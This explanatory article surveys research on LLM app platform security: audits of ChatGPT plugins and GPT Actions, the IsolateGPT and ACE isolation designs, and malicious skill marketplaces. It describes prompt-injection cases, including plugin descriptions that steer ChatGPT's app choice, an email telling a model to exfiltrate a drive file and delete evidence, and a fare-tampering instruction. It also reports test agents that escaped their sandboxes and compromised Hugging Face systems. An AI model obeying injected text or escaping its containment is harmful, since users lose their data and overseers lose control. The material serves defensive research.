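# Umar Iqbal's argument that LLM app ecosystems repeat the security mistakes of earlier platforms

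## The comparison with browsers and phones, and what natural language changes

An LLM platform is a product that is built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, and can run apps made by outside developers. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Vendors have called these apps plugins, GPTs, Actions, tools, connectors and skills. The apps let a chatbot do things the model cannot do by itself, such as search current flights or attach a file to an email. They may also send some of the user's data to a developer the user has never heard of.

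Umar Iqbal, an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at Washington University in St. Louis, has argued since 2023 that vendors opened LLM app platforms without protections that browsers, phones and extension stores had acquired over many years. He came to the question from web privacy. His curriculum vitae lists a dissertation on the subject, internships with the makers of the Brave, Firefox and Safari browsers, and a prize-winning 2023 study of tracking through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which runs third-party apps called skills. His main collaborators on LLM platforms are Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington and Yuhao Wu and Ning Zhang of his own university.

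### How an LLM app works

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses the ChatGPT plugin from Kayak, a travel search company, as its worked example. The plugin consists of two short text files and a web server. One file, the manifest, gives the plugin's name and its app description, which begins "Search flights, stays & rental cars". The other lists the requests that Kayak's server accepts, with a line of English on what each is for and what data it needs. For example, the entry for a flight's origin includes a note that an approximate origin can be used if the user doesn't give one.

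Once a user enables the plugin, the platform copies the description and the list of requests into the context window, the text that the model reads at one time, which also holds the user's messages. When the user asks for a flight, the model compares the question with the descriptions and picks Kayak. It then chooses a type of request from the one-line summaries and fills in the fields, and the platform sends the request to Kayak's server. The platform may add details that the user did not type, such as a country and state. Kayak's server, which ChatGPT's maker OpenAI does not control, sends back data. The model reads that reply too, and writes an answer.

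Throughout this sequence, the model decides which app gets the question and what the app's text may influence. It does this by reading, not by following a fixed rule. A manifest also holds two descriptions, one for the model and one for people browsing the store. Kayak used nearly the same sentence for both, but Iqbal and colleagues point out that a developer could give people and the model different descriptions.

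OpenAI has since replaced plugins with Actions, which have a similar structure. The reliance on text has spread well beyond ChatGPT, to other systems that depend on a model following instructions someone else wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points to Anthropic's Claude skills, the OpenClaw agent's add-ons, and the tool descriptions in MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.

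### What earlier platforms built

Web pages began as simple documents. When they turned into applications, a browser might have a bank and an unknown site open side by side, each running its own code. Browser makers responded with the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one site reading the content of another. But a flaw in the browser code that enforced the policy could defeat it, and that code often handled several sites in one process (a running program with its own memory). Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) recount in *ISOLATEGPT* that such access rules proved inadequate, and browser makers added sandboxes and separate processes, most recently in Chrome's Site Isolation. A page that exploits a flaw in the browser now has a much harder time reaching another site's data, because that data is in a different process.

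A traditional desktop program runs with all the privileges of the person who starts it, so a game can read the same files as a tax program. Phone operating systems instead put each app in its own sandbox, let apps communicate through defined channels, and require apps to get permission before using the camera or the contact list. These restrictions follow the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had set out this principle for computer systems in 1975.

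Browser extensions can often see every page a user visits, so store operators review them before listing them. Review does little good if an extension can fetch new code the next day, which is why Chrome now requires extensions to include all their code in the package that reviewers see. Websites can use a similar tool, Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which a page may load scripts.

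Each of these measures checks data or commands that cross a trust boundary, the line between two sides that do not trust each other. ChatGPT had few such checks in 2023. OpenAI reviewed plugins and imposed some rules on them, but developers kept the code on their own servers, and all enabled plugins shared one conversation.

### The thesis in Iqbal's words

Iqbal and colleagues write that many of the issues they found "are echoes of the challenges in securing previous platforms", such as smartphones and connected household devices. They conclude that in many cases defences "do not need to be invented from scratch", and name some they would borrow. A platform could host the apps' code itself, as phone and web platforms do, so that it sees every update. It could adopt a permission model like a phone's. It could also run each app in a sandbox, as browsers do with sites, and let apps exchange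 information through a defined protocol.

The 2023 paper urges designers to think about security early, because a later fix may mean changing the platform's architecture. Iqbal presented this work in 2024 at PrivacyCon, the US Federal Trade Commission's conference on privacy research, where he had presented the Alexa study two years earlier. In a university interview for Miller's *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems* (2025), he said that people cannot trust these systems "because they are simply unreliable". A later interview, in Miller's *AI agents prompt redesign of web for security, privacy, reliability*, uses an older example, the cookie, which developers added to the web so that a site could remember a visitor between requests, and which companies now use widely for tracking. Iqbal expects more problems of this sort as AI becomes part of the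 web and wants to strengthen the web platform itself.

Wu and colleagues name two characteristics that distinguish LLM platforms from browsers, and both make it harder to copy browsers' security designs.

One difference is that LLM apps deal with the system, and with each other, in natural language. A conventional interface can require a whole number and reject anything else. No comparable test exists for a paragraph of English, so a platform has great difficulty removing harmful instructions from it automatically. The 2023 paper puts the contrast rather strongly in describing programming languages as completely unambiguous, since malicious phone apps do get past reviewers who can inspect their code. The contrast still holds, though. A phone's operating system runs an app's code and only shoppers read its description, whereas on an LLM platform the description itself guides the system's behavior.

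The other characteristic is the amount of automatic interaction. Traditionally, a person who wants to email a file from a cloud drive opens the drive, finds the file and attaches it. On an LLM platform, the model does all this after a single request, and may use things the user said in earlier conversations. Apps therefore need information about what other apps can do, as well as data that the user provided for other purposes. Isolating each app in a sealed sandbox would prevent much of the harm but also remove most of the usefulness.

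### Three apps from 2023

AMZPRO was a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, and its app description instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English. Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plugin but did not use it, then asked ChatGPT in Urdu for a description of a pair of shoes. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but this time it replied in English and kept doing so for the rest of the session. An instruction that should have applied only to the plugin's own work had crossed the boundary between app and platform and affected the whole conversation. English replies are a small nuisance, and the developer may have had an innocent reason to want them. But the researchers worry that a description that can set the language of a session might also direct the model to collect sensitive data.

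Expedia used its plugin description to instruct ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use the plugin for "ANY user's travel-related queries". The researchers installed it alongside plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT sent the questions to Expedia without asking which service the user preferred. Expedia's wording crossed a boundary between apps by affecting whether its rivals received any business. It also kept the user from choosing among the three installed plugins.

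Lexi Shopper recommended products from Amazon and had the word "Amazon" in its description. In the researchers' test, the user mentioned Amazon and asked ChatGPT not to use any third-party service, but ChatGPT called Lexi Shopper anyway, sending the request to an outside developer. A similar mix-up happened with the beauty retailer Tira. When users had both Tira's own plugin and one called Jio, which also sold Tira's goods, ChatGPT could send a request that named Tira to Jio instead.

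The evidence for AMZPRO is stronger than for Expedia and Lexi Shopper because the researchers could compare it with how ChatGPT behaves without the plugin. For the other two, they offer recorded conversations but no parallel run with altered wording, so it is a plausible inference that the capitals or the word "Amazon" caused the result. All of the evidence concerns ChatGPT as it was in June and July 2023. The researchers did not accuse the developers of attacking anyone. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Iqbal (2023) stressed that plugins "could" do harm and that the study had not assessed whether any did.

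Lexi Shopper is arguably the most instructive of the three because it involves no accusation. The word "Amazon" in its description was accurate. A shopping app has to mention the shop, and the model has to infer whether a user who mentions the same shop wants that app. If the model interprets the description too broadly, it sends a private request to a company the user meant to avoid, even without an attack.

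In a higher-stakes example, Wu and colleagues wrote one app for booking doctors' appointments and another for booking flights. Both apps' descriptions asked for personal data without defining it. On a test system without isolation, a user told the medical app about recent heart surgery and later asked for a flight to Paris. The model passed the information about the surgery to the travel app. "Personal data" means different things to a clinic and an airline, and the system had no rule to distinguish the two meanings. A person reviewing either description alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

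### Whether the comparison holds

The sharpest challenge to the analogy comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, writing as David C, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warned security professionals against comparing the two attacks, as many instinctively do. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command into a web form, and a badly written program inserts it into a query, which the database executes. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database cannot treat the input as a command.

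Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, is similar to this mistake, but an LLM lacks a database's separate machinery for commands and data. It predicts the next token, or piece of a word, from a single run of text. David C's example is a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise some instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C thinks these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that there may never be an equivalent of the parameterised query.

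If that is right, at least one defence from older platforms has no counterpart in LLM systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this point. It describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model. It also criticises the two comparisons Iqbal uses most. Android permissions work because an app is fixed code with a set purpose, whereas a general agent takes on whatever task the user describes, so "there is no app developer and there is no app". Browsers can restrict the scripts a page loads because each script comes from a known address and the site's owner chose to include it, but an agent picks up instructions as it works, often with no reliable record of where they came from.

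The remark about Android applies more to general agents than to the platforms Iqbal studied in 2023, which did have apps, developers and a store. David C's argument is a stronger objection, but only to one part of the case. The 2023 paper asks LLM platforms to find ways to interpret app descriptions about as unambiguously as other platforms interpret code. That seems unlikely to work if the model cannot tell a description from an instruction.

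The rest of the case depends much less on the model's judgement, and Iqbal's answer is clearest in IsolateGPT, a design he and his co-authors presented ten months before David C wrote. It gives each app its own instance of the model and passes messages between apps through ordinary software that contains no LLM. Iqbal (2025) wrote on Bluesky that apps exchange messages "only via a central trustworthy module". The design assumes that prompt injection can fool a model, so it puts the boundary around the model, where conventional code can check what goes in and out, rather than relying on the model to maintain one within its own context window.

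David C gives much the same advice. He wants developers to treat an LLM as a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted component that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Because he thinks nobody can fully fix this confusion in an LLM, he advises developers to concentrate on safeguards outside it that limit what the system can do. One simple safeguard is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that a model reading a stranger's email has no access to sensitive tools. He also shares Iqbal's reading of the history. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults became normal. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course. So the comparison still describes how industries behave fairly well, even though it doesn't accurately describe the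 flaw itself.

A boundary around the model still has to be complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which favours this approach, discusses an incident in which OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents found that they could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and they used it to communicate with one another and get onto the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outside attacker directing them. The paper attributes the failure to a gap in the boundary, not to the idea of having one. That seems fair, but most computer systems have everyday conveniences like the one that created this gap.

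Isolation would also work better against one of the three plugins from 2023 than against the other two. It would confine AMZPRO's instruction to AMZPRO's own copy of the model, so the rest of the session could continue in Urdu. Expedia and Lexi Shopper are harder to handle because their descriptions influenced the model's choice between apps, before any app ran. IsolateGPT also makes that choice with a language model that reads app descriptions. When several apps seem suitable, the system asks the user to decide, but a description written to shut out competitors could affect which apps seem suitable. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the descriptions, which makes the system depend a good deal on app review.

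## What audits of OpenAI's app stores found

App review is supposed to stop harmful apps before anyone installs them. Iqbal and his co-authors examined apps that had passed OpenAI's review: plugins in 2023, and GPTs, the customised chatbots that followed them, in 2024. Both times they relied mainly on what developers had written about their own apps, and found some that broke OpenAI's rules.

### The 2023 plugin study

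Iqbal and colleagues started from attacks that earlier researchers had found on websites, phones and connected household devices, and kept those that could also work on an LLM platform. They then asked what users, plugins and the platform could each do to the others with the powers they had. This produced a taxonomy that groups attacks by who attacks whom and for what purpose. The three researchers spent two months revising it, partly based on what they saw in real plugins.

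Umar Iqbal and his colleagues downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, along with the lists of requests the plugins accepted, which were on the developers' servers. They read these by hand, noting what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it needed access to the user's account on another service. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. They added a few later plugins and finished at the end of July.

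Iqbal and his colleagues counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could take over a user's account with another service and 37 that could manipulate users. Fourteen could capture questions on a whole topic, as Expedia's did, and 12 could capture questions meant for another plugin. Six could take over the ChatGPT session, and two could take over the user's computer. A plugin can carry several of these risks, so the counts can't be added to get the number of risky plugins.

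The counts also cover what plugins could do, not what any developer intended. A plugin that manages someone's GitHub repositories needs access to the account and could abuse it, even if its developer is honest. The researchers write that the risks "may not be deliberate attempts by malicious actors" and could come from bugs, poor practice or the lack of a safer option on the platform.

AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug offered to manage a user's servers over SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer and control it. ChatSSHPlug asked for the user's password or private key. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its key to the list their server accepts, then give it the server's address. Either developer could then have logged in at any time, and so could anyone who broke into the developer's systems. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that platforms support such uses through methods like OAuth, which lets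 a user grant a service access without handing over a password.

PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files. The researchers' test conversation included login details, and ChatGPT sent these to the plugin's server with everything else, although the plugin's privacy policy promised not to collect personal information. Reflect Notes, which also received users' conversations, advertised end-to-end encryption, but the researchers saw a conversation go out without it. An export tool has to receive the conversation, but a user who pasted in a password an hour earlier may not be thinking of it when asking for a PDF.

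The Upskillr plugin appeared twice in the store with the same name and code base. One copy ran from upskillr.ai, whose website offered a service that matched the plugin, and the other from bestviewsreviews.com. The bestviewsreviews.com server did not respond when the researchers tried it, and they could not tell whether its owner was malicious. But a reviewer comparing new entries with old ones should have noticed two identical listings.

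### OpenAI's reply, and how far the study tested review

The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI before they published. OpenAI thanked them for helping keep the platform secure but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to it. It asked them to report problems with the model itself, such as made-up answers, through a separate form, which they did. They also replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously.

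OpenAI and the researchers were partly talking about different problems. A stolen SSH key harms the server's owner but not OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI's reply could be accurate about the platform without addressing the risk to users. The researchers also told the plugin developers, and learned that at least one had already reported its problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not done so.

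The study is weaker as a test of the review process. The researchers decided against submitting a deliberately bad plugin, which would have tested the process directly, because it might have harmed real users. They relied instead on what was already in the store and on a public post, which they took to mean that one person was reviewing all the plugins.

Some plugins in the store appeared to break OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI did not allow developers to charge for plugins, yet PlaylistAI's description explained when the user would need to pay. OpenAI banned instructions to ChatGPT in a plugin's replies, but the plugin AI Agents returned a field labelled as instructions for ChatGPT. OpenAI also required correct grammar, but the description of a plugin called SEO contained "ths" and "occurance". Spelling mistakes are harmless to users, but a reviewer who misses one in a short text has probably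 not read it very closely.

### The 2024 study of GPTs

A GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a developer has set up with instructions, files and tools for a particular purpose. Its Actions are the tools that connect it to outside servers, and a user's data can leave OpenAI through them. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) examined about 119,000 GPTs and 4,592 distinct Actions, which they collected in May 2024. OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue, so they took most of the links from a dozen outside directories. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had any Actions. Other companies had written 83% of the Actions, and GPT developers had added them to their GPTs.

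An Action lists the data it requests in short natural-language descriptions, and the crawl found 40,261 of them. Developers described locations in many ways, including as "city, state (Required)" and in French. Three people labelled 1,000 of the descriptions, starting from Android's list of data types. OpenAI's GPT-4o then assigned each remaining description a category and then a data type, using the five most similar labelled examples. About a third of the descriptions did not fit any type on the list. A second model proposed new types for these, and people decided which to keep. The final list had 145 data types in 24 categories and covered 92% of the descriptions.

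Three reviewers then checked 2,013 randomly chosen results and judged 93% of the categories and 92% of the data types correct. Many of the mistakes came from descriptions that were empty or mixed several kinds of data. This accuracy is good enough for broad findings, such as that half of Actions collected at least five types of data and a fifth collected ten or more. Figures for rare data types are less reliable, because a few misclassified descriptions can change them noticeably.

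Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords, API keys or other security credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. That is about 0.4% of all GPTs, or some 500 in the crawl. Most of the cases involved API keys, the codes an online service uses to recognise a customer. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords. One of these, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, claimed to need the user's name and password for OAuth, although OAuth exists largely so that people don't have to share them.

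Actions also had to link to a privacy policy, and a similar method compared each policy with the data the Action collected. A model first picked out the sentences about data collection. It then classified each data type by whether those sentences covered it clearly, vaguely or not at all, or contradicted what the Action did. The policies did not mention most types of data. Of the policy texts that appeared at least four times, 27% were empty, and a few consisted of a single invisible pixel for tracking visitors.

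According to the paper's abstract, only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. The results section gives the same figure for Actions whose policies were consistent with their data collection, but there vague statements count as consistent, so the share with clear policies throughout must be lower. The method was also right only about 87% of the time and tended to flag adequate policies, for instance when a policy used "sex" and the Action used "gender". These errors push the figure down, because one false alarm is enough to disqualify an Action. Most Actions plainly did not disclose everything, but 5.8% is a rough number.

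### Actions that share a GPT

All the Actions in a GPT share one context window, so text from one can influence what the model sends to another. Reading an Action's description alone would not reveal this. About 9% of GPTs with Actions had more than one, and in just over half of those, the Actions connected to different online services.

Healthy Chef, a GPT for recipes, had one Action for finding recipes and another, Adzedek, for advertising. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the recipe Action received the ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the user's entire question, including health details. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions and collected keywords about the conversation. It could use these to track users across GPTs, though the researchers did not show that it did.

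They see this as a repeat of the web's history, in which sites began with a few outside services and now often load dozens, many for advertising. Two Actions, from Zapier and JustPaid, could load further Actions while running, similar to the remote code Chrome no longer allows in extensions. A phone app's privacy policy normally covers the outside services within it, but OpenAI required policies only for individual Actions and did not show users which Actions a GPT contained. Earlier research on virtual-reality apps also found that most data collection went undisclosed.

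The study would miss any data that an Action collects but its description doesn't mention. It also counted GPTs rather than their users, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a popular assistant. The collection probably includes many abandoned experiments. Some GPTs still contained OpenAI's sample Actions, including one for a fictional pet shop, apparently because inexperienced developers had forgotten to remove them.

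In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, a separate group, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), used a standard checklist of six kinds of threat to identify 26 possible attacks on or through GPTs. They fully or partly confirmed 19 in practice. In one simulation, a GPT that checked grammar behaved normally until the user asked it to correct a Word document, and then returned a file of malware. The opening screen assured users that a GPT's developer "can't view your chats", but Tao and colleagues found that a malicious GPT could easily take data from a conversation. Their list includes attacks by users on GPTs, and it doesn't show how common any of the attacks are. The findings support the plugin study's claim that the dangers were real possibilities.

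### Hosting the code

In 2023, developers kept a plugin's description, list of requests and code on their own servers. OpenAI could read the description and the list, and its policy was to remove plugins that changed. It could not see the code, so if a developer changed only that, reviewers would see no difference. Iqbal and colleagues propose that the platform host the code, so that developers would have to submit each new version and users would get only the version the platform had examined. They also want platforms to state their rules clearly and enforce them, which the misspelled SEO plugin suggests OpenAI was not doing.

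Hosting would help most with small, self-contained tools. Kayak's plugin mainly provides access to Kayak's flight database, so the user's travel plans go to Kayak wherever the plugin's code runs. Phone app stores have the same limitation, since they can inspect an app but not the company's servers behind it.

A harder problem is that some harm appears only when a model reads a plugin's description. Magic, a plugin that could arrange travel, had a description reminding ChatGPT that it did not need to ask for personal details such as a name or email address, which a reviewer would have approved of. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, email address, date of birth and some health problems, and only then asked it to arrange a trip. ChatGPT already had the details, so it sent them all to Magic without needing to ask.

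Lexi Shopper's accurate mention of Amazon caused similar trouble. How the model interprets a description depends on the conversation so far and on which other apps the user has installed, and no reviewer can try every combination. A new model may also interpret an old description differently, so an app's behaviour could change even if its developer changes nothing. Testing apps in realistic conversations would catch more problems than reading their descriptions, but it would still cover only a sample of the possible combinations.

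### The rules in 2026

OpenAI opened a new round of submissions in December 2025, when its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced an app directory with review before publication. The company now calls the listings plugins again. Its *Plugin guidelines* have rules against nearly all the problems that the two audits found.

| What the researchers found | OpenAI's rule in 2026 |
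|---|---|
| ChatSSHPlug asked for passwords and private keys | No collecting passwords, API keys or other credentials |
| PDF Exporter received whole conversations | No requests for the full conversation history |
| Two developers listed the same Upskillr plugin | No copycat designs or impersonation |
| Expedia's description claimed all travel questions | No text that steers the model's choice between plugins, and no overly broad triggers |
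| Adzedek received a user's whole question for advertising | No advertisements, and no data beyond what the task needs |

Taken literally, the second rule would keep out even an honest PDF exporter.

The process is also more demanding than it was for GPTs, which OpenAI had warned it might not review at all. Developers must verify their identity and, if their plugin relies on a server, prove that they control the server's domain. For such plugins, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also calls for five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video of it working. Submissions go through automated checks and then to a review team.

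After publication, OpenAI scans the developer's server every day. If the developer has changed a tool's description, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. This solves part of the problem that Iqbal and colleagues described, because a developer can no longer get a harmless description approved and then replace it without another check.

According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and changes to the server take effect before any scan can find them. A developer who leaves the description alone can therefore change what the server does with a user's data without a new review. OpenAI does hold the content of skills, which are packages of instructions and files that a model loads for a particular task. Developers upload this content, and every change requires a new upload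 and another round of checks. OpenAI has thus adopted something close to the hosting proposal for skills, but not for the servers that receive users' data.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs a comparable directory, where it calls connections to outside servers "connectors." It reviews listings at submission and afterwards. Its policy requires narrow, unambiguous descriptions, forbids hidden instructions, and forbids software that directs Claude to fetch new instructions from elsewhere. The last rule closely resembles Chrome's ban on remote code.

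The depth of review varies. Anthropic tests the tools of connectors it labels Verified, but warns that the label "isn't a security audit" and that the developer still controls the tools. Community connectors, according to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, have passed automated checks without an in-depth review. The label affects some features, such as whether a connector's embedded websites are available in Claude, but once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access as a Verified connector's.

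### Malicious skills in open marketplaces

Other marketplaces accept many more submissions and check them much less. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that early in the year, developers could publish a skill on the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, without any formal review. The skill then ran with all the agent's privileges on the user's computer. By November, according to *Skill-Composer* (2026), OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, had over 85,000 skills, and another site, SkillsMP, indexed more than four million skill files, more than any team of human reviewers could read.

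Marketplaces turned to automatic scanning after reports of malicious skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These rates are hard to interpret because the sites use different scanners and may also differ in quality. It would be surprising if nearly half the skills on ClawHub were really dangerous.

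Scanners also miss malicious skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises a campaign that the company AIR Security described in November 2026 and named TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents. Each came with a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder and installed a trojan. AIR Security found 487 public code repositories that still carried the files, though 413 were copies of other repositories. One of the skills was still on Skills.sh and had passed three separate security audits.

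Here, attackers used lookalike listings to carry out the deception that Iqbal and colleagues had only called possible. The case also weakens the argument for hosting, because scanners could inspect the malicious files and still passed them. Access to an app's code helps only if the inspection is good enough. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials, which a check at first publication could not have caught. None of this is evidence of malware in OpenAI's or Anthropic's directories, which have stricter entry rules.

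### Which complaints still hold

The complaint that OpenAI imposed only modest rules and a weak review process was fair in 2023, but OpenAI's written policies have since largely addressed it. How well OpenAI enforces the new rules is harder to judge, because the audits cover plugins and GPTs that predate the current directory. The rules alone are weak evidence of enforcement, since Wu and colleagues found hundreds of GPTs collecting credentials after OpenAI had prohibited it.

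The complaint about code on developers' servers still applies to every ChatGPT plugin that depends on such a server, and to Anthropic's remote connectors. The difficulty with natural language also remains. OpenAI can reject a description that instructs the model to prefer one travel company, but it cannot know from an honest description how a model will interpret it during a conversation about both heart surgery and flights to Paris.

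## Isolating apps from one another

Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to keep apps apart. They posted the design in 2024 under the name SecGPT and published it in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They also built a working version so they could measure what isolation prevents and what its drawbacks are.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the assistant to email John Doe and attach annual_report.pdf from a cloud drive. On an ordinary LLM platform, the email app and the drive app would share one context window. In IsolateGPT, the request goes first to the hub, which acts like an operating system's kernel. The hub has a planner, a memory and an operator. The planner is a language model that reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps. It picks the email app as the main app and the drive app as a helper.

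The operator is conventional software without a language model. With the user's permission, it passes the request and any data the email app needs to that app's spoke. A spoke is a separate process that contains one app and its own model, memory and operator. The operating system restricts what the process can do, and the app can send network requests only to its own root domain.

The model in the email spoke determines that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that apps on the platform offer, but not a list of the apps the user has installed, because a developer could use that information to identify the user. The spoke's operator sends a request for help to the hub, which returns one template for the request and another for the answer, with a temporary identifier in place of the drive app's name. The email spoke fills in the request template, the hub passes it to the drive spoke,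 and the file comes back through the hub. The operators discard any message that does not fit its template.

A template cannot screen free text for malicious instructions, so IsolateGPT leaves that to the user. The user approves the email app's request for help, then the message to the drive app, then the reply. The hub compares each request for help with the plan it made at the start, and the dialog includes a warning if the request was not part of the plan. Finally, the user confirms the email itself because sending it is irreversible, which makes at least four approvals for one attachment. A user can reduce the number by letting the two apps exchange data for a session or permanently, but cannot give permanent permission for irreversible actions.

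### What the design should stop

Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker can get a malicious app into the store, persuade someone to install one from elsewhere, or plant harmful text where a good app will read it. They also assume that the platform and its model are not malicious, although prompt injection can still alter the model's behavior. Under these assumptions, IsolateGPT should keep the attacker from controlling other apps or the platform, and from stealing their data.

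IsolateGPT does not protect an app from content the app itself reads. If a malicious email takes over the email app, the attacker can influence everything in that app's spoke, which may include the rest of the inbox. This is a large exclusion, since many people keep their most sensitive information in their email. IsolateGPT tries only to stop the attack from spreading to other apps. The researchers tested this with real Gmail and Google Drive apps and an email that instructed the model to send out a sensitive document from the drive and delete the evidence. The attack worked on VanillaGPT, a comparison system they built with the same features but no isolation. On IsolateGPT, the email app could not reach the drive without the user's consent.

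They also wrote two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and asked each system to book the cheaper ride. Quick Ride contained a malicious instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. The instruction worked on VanillaGPT, where both apps' instructions reached the same model. On IsolateGPT, it affected only Quick Ride's own spoke, and a separate spoke with no app in it compared the two fares correctly.

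Another test involved no attacker. One app's instructions had the model treat every query as a prompt for fiction, and another's had it diagnose symptoms objectively. When a user mentioned fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT applied both sets of instructions and described fatigue as a mysterious entity spreading through the body. IsolateGPT ran only the diagnosis app.

Isolation was less convenient for the heart patient booking a flight to Paris. IsolateGPT prompted the patient for permission before sharing personal information with the travel app, and the patient refused. This protected the patient's medical history but also withheld their name and email address, which the app then had to request.

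### The large security test

Wu and colleagues took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of prompt injection, and added 544 in which an app tries to steal data from the platform's own memory. They ran all 1,598 on both systems, using GPT-4. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time on VanillaGPT. IsolateGPT showed a permission dialog in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning.

The 20.2% figure counts completed attacks, while the 7.6% figure counts attacks that could succeed only if the user approved them. No users took part, and the researchers' instructions for repeating the test assume that people refuse when they see a warning, in which case none of these attacks would succeed. If everyone approved, up to 7.6% could, so isolation seems to have helped even without careful users. But the test contained only attacks, so it can't show how often the warning would appear on legitimate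 requests, and people who see many false warnings are likely to start ignoring them.

Most attacks failed even on VanillaGPT, which had no protection beyond GPT-4's own training. GPT-4 resisted obvious harm better than quiet theft between apps. Attacks in which one app stole another's data succeeded about a third of the time, while attacks that misused an app to cause harm directly succeeded 10% to 29% of the time. Theft from the platform's memory rarely worked, partly because the attacks used data labels that the memory did not. Those attempts make up a third of the test, so they lower the average success rate for both systems.

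### Time, money and usefulness

On 75.73% of queries, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than VanillaGPT. That figure depends heavily on the mix of queries, because 42 of the 103 used no apps at all. The mean times in seconds show a larger cost where several apps are involved:

| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
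| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 |
| Several apps that collaborate | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 |

The queries where isolation matters most take roughly twice as long. Most of the extra time goes to planning, because each spoke's model has to make its own plan. A real product could be faster, since it would not need to start every spoke from scratch as the researchers did, and they suggest running some steps in parallel. But their software approved every permission request automatically, so the times leave out the seconds a person would spend reading dialogs.

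On a sample of a tenth of the queries, running apps in isolation also cost 1.85 times as much as running them without it. This matters less, because model prices fall quickly. By August 2024, a newer OpenAI model cost about a twelfth as much as the GPT-4 version used in the test.

IsolateGPT scored the same as VanillaGPT on every task with apps, including 95% correct final answers when apps had to collaborate. The other two app tests were typing exercises, one with 26 apps that each typed a single letter. These exercises are good evidence that separating the apps doesn't break the system, but they are much simpler than a task like planning a holiday.

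### ACE's attacks and its alternative

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) at Northeastern University soon found ways around IsolateGPT's protections. In *ACE*, they reported that a malicious app could influence which apps the hub chose, change the result a user saw from another app, or stop a request from finishing. They used the same two ride-hailing apps as Wu and colleagues, but this time IsolateGPT showed a false fare for the legitimate app.

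The attack on planning requires a dishonest app description, and IsolateGPT's designers had assumed that someone vetted the descriptions. The attacks during execution are harder to excuse, because Li and colleagues rate IsolateGPT as vulnerable to them even when every description is honest, and its designers had explicitly set out to stop one app from affecting another. The operators contain no language model, but comparing the two ride apps still requires a model to read what both return.

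ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, the three stages of the alternative design. In the first stage, a planner receives the user's request but no text from any app, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that uses imaginary apps. To summarise a document, for example, the program might use one imaginary app to load the file and another to summarise the text. In the second stage, a model matches each imaginary app to an installed one. It assesses each pair separately, so one app's description cannot affect how a competitor is assessed.

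Before anything runs, ACE checks where the program would send data. If a user labels bank details as financial and clears the email app only for personal data, ACE rejects a plan to email the bank details. In the last stage, each app runs in its own container, and ACE treats its reply strictly as the type of data the app declared. If a fare app should return a number but returns a paragraph of instructions, the result is an error, and no model reads the paragraph to decide what to do next.

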